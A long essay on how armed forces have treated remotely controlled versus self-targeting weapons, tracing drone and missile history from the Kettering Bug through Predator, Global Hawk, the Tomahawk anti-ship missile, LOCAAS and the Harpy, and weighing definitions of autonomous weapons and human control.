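# Why militaries have favoured remote control over autonomous weapons, and what that predicts for military AI

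## What separates a remotely controlled weapon from an autonomous one?

Uncrewed weapons, such as armed drones, guided missiles, torpedoes and ground robots, travel to their targets with nobody aboard. Inventors have worked on them for more than a century. In 1916 the American John Hays Hammond Jr. invented an "electric dog" that chased light, and promised that it would guide boats and torpedoes to their targets. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn recount this in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026).

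People control an uncrewed weapon either by steering it remotely or by fixing beforehand how it will behave. Most weapons mix the two. For decades armed forces have bought machines that fly and steer themselves, while mostly leaving people to choose what to attack. They may have done so because they prefer weapons they can closely control, or because the technology was poor, the law strict and the price high. The reason matters in practice now that jamming cuts the link to the operator and armed forces are buying general-purpose AI models.

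### Autonomy belongs to functions

In teleoperation, or remote control, a person steers the machine and makes its decisions from a distance over a data link (a radio, satellite or cable connection). Military drones have mostly worked this way. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, described them as aircraft with fairly little automation and a person in control of any weapons use at all times. A drone's autopilot may still hold its altitude or land it. These are automatic functions, which the machine performs alone by fixed rules.

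An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. This definition follows the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which also counts weapons that an operator supervises and can override, according to the text in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

Autonomy is a much broader idea. It means a machine's ability to do a task without human input, so calling a weapon autonomous means little without naming the task. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) followed this principle in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, compiling a dataset of 381 military systems that looks at their functions instead of classifying whole machines as autonomous or not. Using a weapon can involve selecting a target, moving, navigating and homing in on the target.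 The weapon can do some of these tasks alone and depend on a person for the others.

Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American attack drone, combined remote control with autonomy. Operators chose the target and flew the drone remotely until its final dive. From then on, it could pursue the target on its own even if the data link failed, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

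### Three dimensions

Scharre and Horowitz distinguish three things people may mean when they call a machine autonomous: the person's role while the machine works, the complexity of the machine, and the kind of decision people have handed over to it.

A person's role is described as being in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each attack. With a person on the loop, the machine attacks unless that person stops it. When people are out of the loop, nobody can intervene. Being on the loop can give a person little control. Scharre and Horowitz concede that when an attack takes only seconds, the supervisor may be too late to prevent the first wrong shot and able only to prevent the next.

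A more complex machine does not always leave less to people. A landmine follows one rule, which Boulanin and Verbruggen write out: if the weight on the mine is between X and Y kilograms, detonate. A robot vacuum cleaner also uses a map of the floor, and more complex systems weigh several courses of action against a goal. Engineers use "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" for increasing degrees of sophistication, but they disagree about where one ends and the next begins. A fighter pilot attacking beyond visual range cannot see the enemy aircraft and relies on a computer to interpret the radar data, but still decides whether to fire. No one approves a landmine's explosion, even though the mine is a much simpler machine.

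To show why the kind of decision matters, Scharre and Horowitz compare a mine with a toaster. Both work by a simple switch and leave the human out of the loop once they are running, but people campaign against mines because the stakes are higher.

Governments use different criteria to define autonomous weapons, which explains much of the confusion. The American definition depends on the operator's role, not the weapon's technical sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service has pointed out. Britain's 2017 definition, which Boulanin and Verbruggen reproduce, required a system capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that flies a search pattern and dives into any radar that meets its targeting criteria, fits the American definition. It hardly fits the British one, because it follows programmed rules without understanding intent. Officials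 using these two definitions could therefore agree about how the Harpy works but disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist.

### One truck, four weapons

Suppose an army wants to destroy a supply truck.

A military might send a remotely piloted drone to destroy an enemy truck. The crew, perhaps a continent away, finds the truck on camera, judges that it is a military vehicle and fires. The autopilot holds the drone's altitude, and people do the rest. If the missile follows a laser spot that the crew keeps on the truck, the crew can still move the spot to an empty field when a bus pulls up alongside, so the last human choice comes seconds before impact.

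A planner might instead take the truck's position from a reconnaissance photograph and enter the coordinates into a cruise missile. The missile flies there on its own, navigating by satellite signals or by comparing the ground below with a stored map. It has no part in choosing the target, which is the place where the truck was photographed. The last human choice is the launch, which can come several hours before impact. If the driver leaves in the meantime, the missile hits bare ground or another vehicle that has parked there. Some later missiles, such as the Block IV Tomahawk, have a link that lets people redirect them in flight.

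A pilot who can see the truck can instead use a homing missile. The pilot picks the truck, locks the missile's seeker on to it and fires. If the truck drives off, the missile steers itself to follow. The last human choice is again the launch, usually seconds or minutes before impact. Some missiles lock on only after launch. The seeker on such a missile will follow anything that matches its target pattern, so the pilot must fire at a moment and in a direction that leave only the intended truck in its view.

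Finally, the army might use a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target to strike. An officer marks a box on the map, sets "trucks" as the class of target, allows two hours and launches. Target recognition software, which classifies what a sensor detects as a target or not, checks each vehicle in the box, and the munition dives on the first match. The software therefore determines which truck is hit, and whether it belongs to the enemy or to a farmer. The officer makes the last human choice at launch, before anyone knows whether the box contains a truck. With a data link, the munition could send back a picture and wait for approval, which would put the officer in the loop. If it instead dived after ten seconds unless the officer objected, the officer would be on the loop.

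The last weapon differs from the others in whether a person picked this particular truck, not in how long it goes without human contact, since the cruise missile may fly alone for longer. Scharre and Horowitz base their definition on that point, and word it so that only people "decide". They also suggest plainer names, "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" weapons. The lawyer Aurel Sari, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), likewise calls selecting a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. On this view, a person who sets the search terms has not picked the target. A draft from the United Nations expert group on these weapons, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has a clause to that effect.

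### Where the line blurs

Germany's Zaunkönig, a homing torpedo of the Second World War, ran straight for 400 metres, then steered by two underwater microphones towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submariners fired it at a ship they had already found, because sending it into the open sea to look for one would have wasted it. Some critics object that a homing missile also selects its target, since its seeker picks one signal among many. Scharre and Horowitz reply that, by that definition, autonomous weapons would be some seventy years old and the debate about them pointless.

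Their best evidence is a comparison of two weapons that both home on enemy radars. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and flies at no more than 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay up for 2.7 hours. A searching weapon doesn't need a more sophisticated sensor than a homing weapon, but it does need time to search. A HARM launched without a known radar to aim at would almost certainly hit nothing, so its users have to choose a target first, while the Harpy can stay up long enough to find one itself.

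This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it makes the category depend on use, and use has awkward middle cases.

 

Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones hunt them down one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what a person chose. In September 2026 the chair of the UN expert group distinguished between a formation that military personnel have themselves identified and a class of targets within which the system finds its own, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. That distinction helps with the officer's box of trucks, but it doesn't settle whether the scattered tanks are still the formation that personnel identified.

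The same machine can also work in several ways. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack, as Just Security recounts. The chair's reading depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose, so the Altius would probably count as autonomous. Under the American definitions, the same drone with the same operator can count as semi-autonomous. Armed forces' practice is a better guide to what they want. If an army buys a weapon that can pick targets but keeps that ability switched off, this suggests that it wants people to choose the targets, or at least that its lawyers have advised it to have them do so.

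No treaty defines the boundary between remotely controlled and autonomous weapons. The expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, but the report characterises autonomous weapons without formally defining them (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Further talks in November ended with an agreement to continue talking but no firm commitment (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Horowitz and Kahn propose asking how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, rather than whether it is autonomous. The truck example supports their approach, because a box one kilometre wide on an empty military road leaves the software much less discretion than a box containing a town.

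### Reliability and predictability

How much discretion a commander will accept depends partly on how the machine fails. Reliability is how often a machine does the right thing. Predictability is how well its users can tell beforehand what it will do, including how it will fail. The two are easy to confuse, and the draft UN report listed them as separate requirements, as the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

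An invented example shows how a more reliable program can be less predictable. Two target-recognition programs each classify 1,000 vehicles, 800 by day and 200 by night. Program A makes no mistakes by day but gets half the night vehicles wrong, so it makes 100 errors and is 90 per cent reliable. Program B makes only 50 errors, so it is 95 per cent reliable, but its errors are spread evenly across day and night and nobody can find a pattern in them.

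Many commanders would prefer A even though B is more reliable. If they fly only by day, A makes no errors on 800 vehicles, while B still makes about 40. Human checking also works better with A, because a person who reviews the 200 night vehicles will see all of its errors. Reviewing 200 of B's vehicles at random will turn up only about 10 of its 50 errors. Predictability isn't enough by itself, though, because a weapon that predictably fails to launch is useless.

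More complex systems tend to be less predictable. Users who know the rules of a rule-based system can work out what it will do. With a more autonomous aircraft, they may be able to foresee the overall activity but not the individual actions, according to a definition that Boulanin and Verbruggen quote. Image recognition adds errors that no person would make. In one experiment Boulanin and Verbruggen describe, researchers altered a picture of a lion in ways invisible to the human eye, and the software labelled it a library. In another, software assigned images that meant nothing to people to familiar categories with over 99 per cent confidence. These experiments date from the mid-2010s and are a poor guide to today's error rates, but they show why a good average score may not reassure an officer who has to answer for a bad strike.

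### The claim to test

Armed forces have readily accepted machines that fly, navigate and chase a target on their own once a person has picked it, but they have resisted machines that choose which object or person to attack. The common remark that militaries prefer remote control to autonomy therefore looks too crude. Navies and air forces have bought cruise missiles and homing torpedoes for decades, and these are not remotely controlled in any ordinary sense.

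The claim that militaries have resisted autonomous weapons could turn out to be false. Large purchases of weapons that search for their own targets would count against it, especially if the buyers had remotely controlled alternatives that worked as well. There are already exceptions. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found weapons in service that could acquire and engage targets alone, though most were defensive and under human supervision, and loitering weapons were the only offensive kind. An army that rejects a machine because it cannot tell a truck from a tractor may also have no objection to machine judgement as such. If the resistance is real, it is odd in institutions that teach mission command, the doctrine that a superior states the aim and leaves the method to subordinates. It is perhaps less odd given what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone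 who acts for you to do what you want when you cannot watch everything.

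## Why did military drones end up with pilots on the ground?

The first military drones had no pilot, even on the ground. Engineers set the course before launch, and nobody could change it afterwards. Remote pilots came later. In the mid-1990s, trained pilots flew the American Predator, the best-known drone, with a stick and rudder pedals, although other uncrewed aircraft could already take off and land by themselves. Military drones therefore didn't progress steadily from remote control to autonomy, and part of the puzzle is why the US Air Force had people do by hand what a computer could already do.

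### Preset flight and its misses

The Kettering Bug, an American design of 1917, was a small biplane carrying 82 kilograms of explosive. A gyroscope kept it level and on course, and a barometer set its height. The propeller's turns measured the distance, and after a set number the wings folded and the Bug fell to earth, as Rogers (2018) describes in *The Idea of Drone Warfare Is Older Than You May Think*. Henry Arnold, who later commanded the US Army Air Forces, said that it could come within about 90 metres of its target after a 64-kilometre flight, but it rarely did. The Army ordered 25, according to Clark's *Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles*. According to *Kettering Aerial Torpedo "Bug"*, by the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, the manufacturer had built fewer than 50 by the Armistice, none saw combat, and money for further work ran out in the 1920s.

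In the Second World War the Americans put a person back in control, by radio. For Operation Aphrodite the Army Air Forces stripped old B-17 bombers and packed them with explosives. The bombers couldn't take off safely on their own, so two men flew each one up, handed control to a second aircraft and parachuted out. Schneider and MacDonald, in *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, count 14 missions by Aphrodite and its Navy counterpart. Four crew members died, including John F. Kennedy's older brother, and no drone successfully bombed its target. A Navy squadron in the Pacific did better in the autumn of 1944 using purpose-built assault drones with television cameras in their noses. A controller in a following aircraft watched the picture and steered the drone into its target. The squadron used about fifty drones and hit many Japanese positions, but the Navy was already winning with ordinary carrier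 aircraft and shut the programme down.

The next drone used in combat in large numbers, the Lightning Bug, went back to preset flight. It was a jet-powered target drone that the Air Force converted for photography and flew over China and Vietnam from 1964. *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010) tells its history from declassified documents. A transport aircraft released the drone in the air, and it flew a programmed route, then came down by parachute for a helicopter to catch. Each mission took almost 30 people. The Air Force flew more than 3,400 combat sorties and lost about 200 drones in combat, out of more than 1,000 built. The programme cost about $5.8 billion in 2010 dollars, excluding its substantial operating costs.

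The drone navigated poorly, typically drifting off course by 3 per cent of the distance flown. It would be nearly 10 kilometres off course after flying 320 kilometres, and more than 14 after another 160-kilometre photographic run. The camera could tolerate such errors from high altitude, but most missions after 1967 flew at low level, where the drone had to pass within about 1.5 kilometres of the target. Before the 1973 ceasefire, it photographed fewer than half of the planners' chosen targets. In June 1972 the Air Force turned to remote control to correct these errors, fitting some drones with a nose television camera so that an officer in the launch aircraft could see where the drone was going and adjust its course.

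Commanders valued the drone because it could go where they would not send a crew. During the bombing of Hanoi in December 1972, under monsoon cloud, it flew 77 reconnaissance sorties, while crewed jets flew 12. The Air Force then spent heavily on successors but fielded none of them, and by 1979 it had disbanded its last drone unit. Ehrhard attributes this to cost, poor navigation, radio links that Soviet forces could have jammed in Europe, and better alternatives such as the stealth fighter and the cruise missile.

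Ehrhard looked for pilots who had obstructed drones and found no case "of any consequence", although many people have explained this history as pilots protecting their jobs. He was a retired Air Force colonel advising its chief of staff, so he is not a neutral witness, and his own account includes a general who "wanted no part of unmanned aircraft". But two Air Force chiefs of staff in the 1970s, John Ryan and George Brown, promoted drones enthusiastically, which simple pilot prejudice can't explain.

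A secret project of the 1980s gives a better clue to what made officers uneasy. The Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System was to be a giant stealth drone that flew without a pilot's moment-to-moment control. The plan was to buy eight for $10 billion. Air Force officials reportedly insisted that the prototype carry a pilot and that the final design have room for a removable two-seat cockpit. They may simply have distrusted a machine that flew itself, but they also had reason to worry about losing such a secret and expensive aircraft over hostile territory. The government cancelled the project in 1992, before the drone had flown.

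Automatic flight already worked. The Condor, an experimental drone with a 61-metre wingspan, made test flights in the same decade under computer control from take-off to landing. When a fault pushed its rudder to one side, the software moved the other control surfaces to compensate, and it landed safely. Each Condor might have cost as much as $40 million.

### How Predator got its pilots

Predator grew out of Amber, a cheap long-endurance drone that the Israeli designer Abraham Karem had built for the Pentagon's research agency. Karem kept developing the design after the government cancelled it. In the winter of 1992 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted continuous surveillance of the former Yugoslavia, where satellites gave them only snapshots. Allan Rutherford, a Navy captain in the Pentagon's joint drone office, proposed a larger version of Karem's aircraft. Predator first flew in July 1994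 and was over Bosnia a year later. Satellite navigation had solved the problem that plagued the Lightning Bug, and a satellite data link let the crew control the aircraft from beyond the horizon.

Rutherford was not an aviator, but according to Ehrhard he insisted on rated pilots (people with a military pilot's qualification) because a large drone would share foreign airspace with other aircraft. The unit that first took Predator to war belonged to the Army, and the Air Force had contributed only one pilot.

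The Air Force then made an all-out bid to control the aircraft. Its chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, saw that Predator would enter service with or without him, and he believed the Army would crash it, as it was already crashing its smaller Hunter drones. He assigned experienced pilots and said that "if Predator fails, it won't be because of our pilots". The Air Force won control in 1996, when nobody was yet proposing to let Predator attack anything. So the decision to use pilots came from an airspace problem and a rivalry between services, and neither had much to do with whether a machine should choose targets.

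The Predator first carried weapons in 2001, after lawyers had considered whether an armed drone would break the 1987 treaty with Moscow that banned medium-range ground-launched cruise missiles. Rogers counts 57 drone strikes under President George W. Bush and 542 under President Obama. By Obama's presidency, the Air Force was also buying the Reaper, a bigger, faster drone developed from the Predator that could carry up to 14 missiles.

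Schroer, who flew Predators for the Air National Guard, describes the work in *Autonomous Warplanes* (2016). In the control station, a pilot flies the aircraft and is responsible for it, while a sensor operator points the cameras and the laser. Their commands travel by fibre-optic cable to a ground terminal, up to a satellite and down to the aircraft, and video comes back the same way. Schroer says Predator has essentially no autonomy beyond a limited ability to follow a preset route home when the link fails, and rates it as less automated than most crewed aircraft.

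The satellite link also delays the pilot's control of the aircraft. These satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, so a radio signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and back down. The video must make that trip to reach the pilot, and the pilot's command must make it to reach the aircraft, for a total of about half a second. Processing and relays add more, and the usual estimates of the full delay are between one and two seconds. This hardly matters when the crew is circling a house. But on a landing approach at 130 kilometres an hour, the aircraft covers 36 metres every second, and a gust of wind has already passed by the time the pilot's correction takes effect.

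Remote control did not save much labour either. The Air Force said in 2011 that it needed 168 people to keep one Predator on patrol around the clock, including relief crews, mechanics, the team that launched and landed the aircraft, and the analysts who watched the video.

Commanders wanted Predator anyway, because it could stay up for most of a day on about 270 kilograms of fuel, a tired crew could hand over to a fresh one in mid-flight, and a specialist anywhere could look at the same picture. The task also suited a human operator. A crew watching a compound for hours can't program a route in advance, because what it does next depends on who comes out of the door. This explains why people steered Predator and aimed its cameras and missiles, but not why a pilot had to land it.

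### Two ways to land the same kind of aircraft

The US Army bought a close relative of Predator, first called Sky Warrior and now Gray Eagle. The Register (2009) described how the Army's approach differed from the Air Force's. The Air Force required a fully qualified pilot, an officer trained on crewed aircraft, to control a Predator or Reaper at all times. For take-off and landing, that pilot sat in a station beside the runway to reduce the signal delay, then passed the aircraft to a crew in the United States. The Army intended Sky Warrior to land itself, as its smaller Shadow drone already did. The Army's operators were mostly enlisted soldiers, who did not need previous flying experience.

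The Army had a practical reason to automate. Some earlier drones needed an "external pilot", who stood near the runway and steered by eye with a hand-held controller. *Aviation Rated Crew Members*, a briefing slide from about 1999 preserved by the Federation of American Scientists, attributes most of one such drone's accidents to the external pilot's role in take-off and landing. It puts the drone's overall accident rate at the same level as Predator's.

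The Air Force's overall drone loss rate looks respectable. The U.S. Air Force's *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time* gives 3.23 losses per 100,000 flight hours for Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk together, compared with more than 12 accidents per 100,000 hours in general aviation, which is mostly private flying. For Predator alone, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a rate of about 6.6 and falling.

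Rates per flight hour make aircraft that fly long sorties look safer, because landing accidents depend on the number of landings. Suppose a drone sortie lasts 20 hours and a private flight lasts one. The drones then make 5,000 landings in 100,000 hours and lose one aircraft in about 1,550 flights, while private aircraft have one accident in about 8,300 flights. On these assumptions the drones' apparent advantage disappears, although the sortie lengths are only illustrative and a "loss" is a narrower category than an "accident".

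The causes of accidents are more useful evidence. Equipment failures were the main factor in Predator accidents from 1997 to 2006. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a research psychologist working with the Air Force attributed 83 per cent of more recent ones to human error. Crews lacked skill or knowledge, fixed their attention on one thing, or coordinated badly. This fits the case for automatic landing but doesn't prove it, because the figure covers every phase of flight, and the share of accidents that people cause also rises when engines and electronics get better.

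A separate study would be needed to settle whether the Army's method was safer. It would have to count accidents per landing for both aircraft and sort them by cause, as Williams did in a review of Army, Navy and Air Force drone accidents for the Federal Aviation Administration. It would also have to compare the aircraft at the same age, because new types crash more often. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, warn against comparing the accident rate of a fleet with 140,000 flight hours to that of a fleet with more than four million. Gray Eagle entered service some fifteen years after Predator, so its makers could learn from Predator's crashes. A lower rate for the Army could come from the newer design, the landing software or the training of the crews, and simply comparing the two services would not separate these causes.

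The Air Force later began training drone operators who were not rated pilots in the traditional sense, a plan that Air & Space Forces Magazine described in *Rated to Fly*, and it eventually gave the Reaper automatic take-off and landing. It therefore had no fixed objection to machines that land themselves, though its habits slowed the change.

The Army's choice did not make Gray Eagle an autonomous weapon either. Soldiers still find the target on the screen and fire the missile. Although the two services disagreed about who should fly the aircraft and how, both thought a person should pick the target.

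### Keyboard and mouse

The Air Force had already accepted Global Hawk, a drone that needs no control stick. It is a jet with a 35-metre wingspan, built to photograph the ground from nearly 20 kilometres up for a day or more. Software flies it, including takeoff and landing on ordinary runways, while a person directs it with a keyboard and mouse. Scharre (2015) observes in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* that it isn't obvious that such an aircraft is "remotely piloted", although the Air Force calls it that.

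Global Hawk weakens the idea that airmen rejected automatic flight in itself. It differed from Predator partly because of how each programme began. Predator was developed from an existing airframe and reached a war zone within a year of its first flight. Global Hawk's designers planned on automatic flight from the start, and writing and testing the software for this delayed the programme more than anything else did.

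They also paid in money. *Nightfall and the Cloud* (Kreuzer, 2015) lists Gray Eagle at $4.33 million per aircraft, Reaper at $11.38 million and Global Hawk at between $46 million and $80 million. These prices reflect size and sensors as well as software. Gray Eagle is the cheapest of the three and lands itself, so automatic landing must have been affordable by the time the Army bought that aircraft, though it might not have been for Predator in 1994.

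The Air Force estimated in 2011 that Global Hawk needed about 300 people for one continuous patrol, compared with Predator's 168, because more sensors produce more material for analysts. Having one person run several aircraft would be more likely to reduce staffing. Scharre wrote in 2015 that this was already technically possible, but that a cultural assumption of one person per aircraft was holding it back. This is a clearer case than the landing dispute of a habit that lasted longer than the reasons for it, although an operator with four aircraft can still watch only one target closely at a time.

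Global Hawk also carries no weapons. The Air Force allowed the most automation in the large drone that could not attack anyone.

### The carrier drone that became a tanker

The US Navy went further with the X-47B, a tailless jet about the size of a fighter. The programme had cost $813 million by January 2012, according to Kreuzer. In July 2013 the aircraft landed on the carrier *George H. W. Bush*, which naval pilots regard as one of their hardest tasks. Software guided it to the moving deck while operators on the ship supervised. After two landings that day, it detected a fault in one of its navigation computers on the next approach and diverted to an airfield ashore, as programmed. In 2015 it refuelled from a tanker in flight, and the Navy then retired both X-47Bs.

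The X-47B was a demonstrator that the Navy had always meant to replace, but officials could not agree on its successor. Some wanted a stealthy bomber that could penetrate enemy air defences, while others wanted a cheaper surveillance aircraft for places where it was unlikely to be shot at. The argument went on for years, with influential members of Congress pressing for the bomber. In early 2016 the Pentagon dropped both ideas and asked for a tanker. In 2018 Boeing won the contract for the tanker, the MQ-25 Stingray, with $805 million for the first four aircraft.

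The case for a drone tanker was good. Navy fighters were spending perhaps a fifth to a third of their sorties refuelling other fighters, which wore out expensive aircraft on dull work. A drone tanker would free them for other missions and extend the air wing's reach. It threatened nobody's role, because few Navy pilots wanted to fly tankers, and it needed less stealth and less new software than a drone bomber.

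The Navy's choice of an unarmed role after the X-47B is only weak evidence that it feared machine judgement. The choice gives some support to those who believe that the services dislike autonomous weapons, since the Navy had already proved the hardest part of the flying, landing on a ship. But the landings showed nothing about whether software could find and identify a target in defended airspace, and a strike drone could have kept a person in the loop. The decision mainly shows that the Navy preferred a modest aircraft it could agree on at a time of tight budgets. Schneider and MacDonald, who stress the beliefs and identities of the people who buy weapons, would probably give the pilots' interests more weight.

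### Drones that fly beside fighters

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft come closest to combining automatic flight with an armed mission. These jet drones accompany crewed fighters, carry missiles or sensors, and should cost at most about a third as much as an F-35, so that commanders can afford to lose some. General Atomics, the maker of Predator, and Anduril each built a prototype, and both first flew in the second half of 2025. Anduril said nobody was at a stick and throttle, even on its aircraft's first flight.

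A fighter pilot has no attention to spare for flying a second aircraft, so the Predator method won't work. In an October 2025 demonstration, the pilot of an F-22 fighter used a tablet in the cockpit to give tasks to an older General Atomics drone, and the drone's software did the flying. The new aircraft are meant to work the same way. As of late 2026, they can take off, follow a route, keep their place beside another aircraft and land without a person steering. A human commander gives the drone its task, and under the Air Force's stated policy a human also decides whether it may use a weapon.

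Ten years earlier, Kreuzer had expected roughly this. He thought automating the release of weapons would be much harder than automating routine flight, for legal and technical reasons, and that people would remain as supervisors. Policy is now the main reason a person still makes the firing decision. An aircraft that can fly to a position and keep tracking an enemy jet on radar has most of the equipment it needs to attack it, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows officials to approve such a system after a senior review.

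## What became of missiles built to find their own targets?

The US Navy deployed a missile that used radar to search for a ship and attacked the one it found, decades before the US Air Force had to decide whether a drone could fire without a person's approval. The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s. The Air Force developed a small flying weapon that hunted for missile launchers and tanks, tested it successfully and never fielded it. Israel built a weapon that hunts for radars, and armed forces still use it. These cases are a more direct test than drones of whether armed forces reject weapons that choose their own targets, because these weapons existed and more or less worked.

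### The Tomahawk that hunted ships

The US Navy developed the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) in response to the growth of the Soviet fleet. Its designers adapted a nuclear cruise missile to carry a 450-kilogram conventional warhead and a guidance system derived from that of the Harpoon, a shorter-range anti-ship missile, according to Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a post on a naval history blog. The new missile could reach about 460 kilometres, far beyond the range of any ship's own sensors. The Soviet navy solved this problem by sending aircraft to watch the target and pass corrections to the missile in flight. American submarines relied on stealth, and their doctrine ruled out this method.

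The missile therefore had to make up for old information about the ship's position. Former deputy defense secretary Robert Work (2021) explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that the crew fired it along a bearing with an estimated range. If it had found nothing by the time it had flown that distance, it used radar to search the area the ship could have reached since launch. A receiver that detected radar signals typical of the intended ship was supposed to keep the missile from attacking the first ship it found.

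The area to search grows quickly with delay. Suppose a report of a warship's position is one hour old at launch and the flight takes half an hour. At 30 knots (56 kilometres an hour), the ship could be anywhere within 84 kilometres of the reported position, an area of about 22,000 square kilometres, slightly larger than Wales. With a fresh report, the radius would be 28 kilometres and the area about 2,500 square kilometres. Tripling the delay makes the area nine times as large, and a larger area contains more tankers and fishing boats.

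In one simulation in the 1980s, the Navy fired 139 of these missiles. Only 17 hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships, and the other 61 apparently hit nothing. The Navy had wanted 90 per cent to hit the intended ship, but only 12 per cent did. Naval Gazing points out that half the missiles hit some enemy ship, which is not bad for an all-out war against the Soviet fleet. But one in ten of the missiles that hit anything hit a neutral ship, which could have been a disaster in a crisis short of war.

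Doubts about the missile arose before it entered service. In 1981 Congress's auditors, the GAO, reported that nobody had officially approved the need for it and that the threat it addressed was relatively low. According to GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs*, tests and exercises had shown that the Navy's ability to find and identify ships over the horizon was seriously limited. Each TASM would cost about $4.4 million, including its share of the programme's costs, compared with $886,000 for a Harpoon.

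The Navy withdrew the missile in 1994 and converted its stock to strike land targets, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*. It had never fired one in combat. By then, the fleet the missile was meant to sink was largely no longer a threat, and Naval Gazing links the Navy's quick decision to the end of the Cold War. Hits on the wrong targets had also caused much dissatisfaction, but they resulted largely from outdated targeting data.

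The Harpoon had a seeker very similar to that of the Tomahawk anti-ship missile. It has a range of about 110 kilometres and covers that distance in under ten minutes, in which time a ship at 30 knots travels about eight kilometres. If the Navy's officers had objected to a radar picking out a ship, they would have had reason to object to both missiles, but the Navy kept the Harpoon and gave up only the missile that made a long search.

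### LOCAAS

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews launched Scud missiles from trucks and drove away before aircraft could find them. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a winged munition of about 45 kilograms with a small jet engine, was meant to hunt such launchers, as well as tanks and air-defence vehicles. Work writes that it could fly about 110 kilometres and then search an area of 160 square kilometres.

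The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) searched for targets with a laser radar, which sweeps a laser beam over the ground and times the reflections to build up the three-dimensional shape of each object. Software compared the shapes with a library of approved targets, and the weapon attacked only if it found a match. The match also determined whether the warhead would explode as a long rod against thick armour, a slug from further away or fragments against soft targets. The Air Force wanted each weapon to cost less than $30,000, assuming that it bought 12,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists page *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*. A B-2 bomber could have carried 192 of them.

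The tests went well. An early version without an engine picked a Scud launcher out of an array of tanks after being released from a light aircraft 1.8 kilometres away, as Warwick reported in Flight International. In a 2003 test of the powered version, the seeker found the valid target and the weapon photographed it with a camera carried in place of a warhead. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin (2003), still called it "a laboratory program". These were a handful of flights against targets the testers had set out, so they are weak evidence of how the weapon would perform over a road full of lorries and tractors.

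On 21 October 2005 Lockheed flew its Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which never entered service, with an operator in the loop. The weapon covered more than 74 kilometres in about 15 minutes, searched its area and reported the targets it identified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed said the test demonstrated data links and a "successful redirect of the weapon", as quoted in SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005).

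Work gives the most direct explanation. He writes that Pentagon leaders thought the risk of attacking the wrong target was too high, especially with larger search areas or longer flights. A data link would have let a person check the target, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to jam. Work's account is the best evidence that American leaders turned down a working weapon because it chose its own targets.

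Work's account is weaker than it looks, though. He was at a think tank in 2006, so he may not have seen the decision he describes. He also supports his explanation with a requirement from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in November 2012, seven years after the last of these tests. Officials may well have had the same worry earlier, but they could not have been applying the directive. Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* records the cancellation without giving a reason.

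Documents from the time show more ordinary troubles. In May 1997 officials removed LOCAAS from a list of candidate demonstrations. An Air Force briefing slide, FAS's *Powered LOCAAS ACTD*, cites doubts about the maturity of the laser radar and target recognition, a concept that needed more work, and the Army's refusal to pay. Later, Flight International reported a funding shortfall, which Lockheed proposed to cover with about $15 million. The Pentagon was also considering LOCAAS alongside a small Boeing bomb, and the Air Force later bought a small bomb that glides to coordinates a person chooses.

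The Air Force's combat command, which would have used LOCAAS, wanted the weapon, at least in 1998. It ranked LOCAAS first among its weapons demonstrations, according to another slide, FAS's *Powered LOCAAS ATD*.

Money and fear of wrong targets are hard to separate here because adding a data link to reduce the risk of wrong targets made the weapon more expensive. If the link cost $10,000, for example, it would raise the price of a $30,000 weapon by a third, and LOCAAS was attractive because it was cheap enough to use in large numbers. From the evidence, I think worry about wrong targets was real and probably important, but it ended LOCAAS only in combination with a tight budget and a simpler rival.

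### Harpy, Harop and Brimstone

Israel's Harpy has lasted much longer. Surface-to-air missiles shot down more than 200 American aircraft in Vietnam, and air forces began sending crews to provoke missile batteries into revealing their radars so that other aircraft could attack them. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* traces loitering munitions to this dangerous job, which the Harpy does with nobody aboard. Israel has sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China, and Scharre and Horowitz mention allegations that China copied it.

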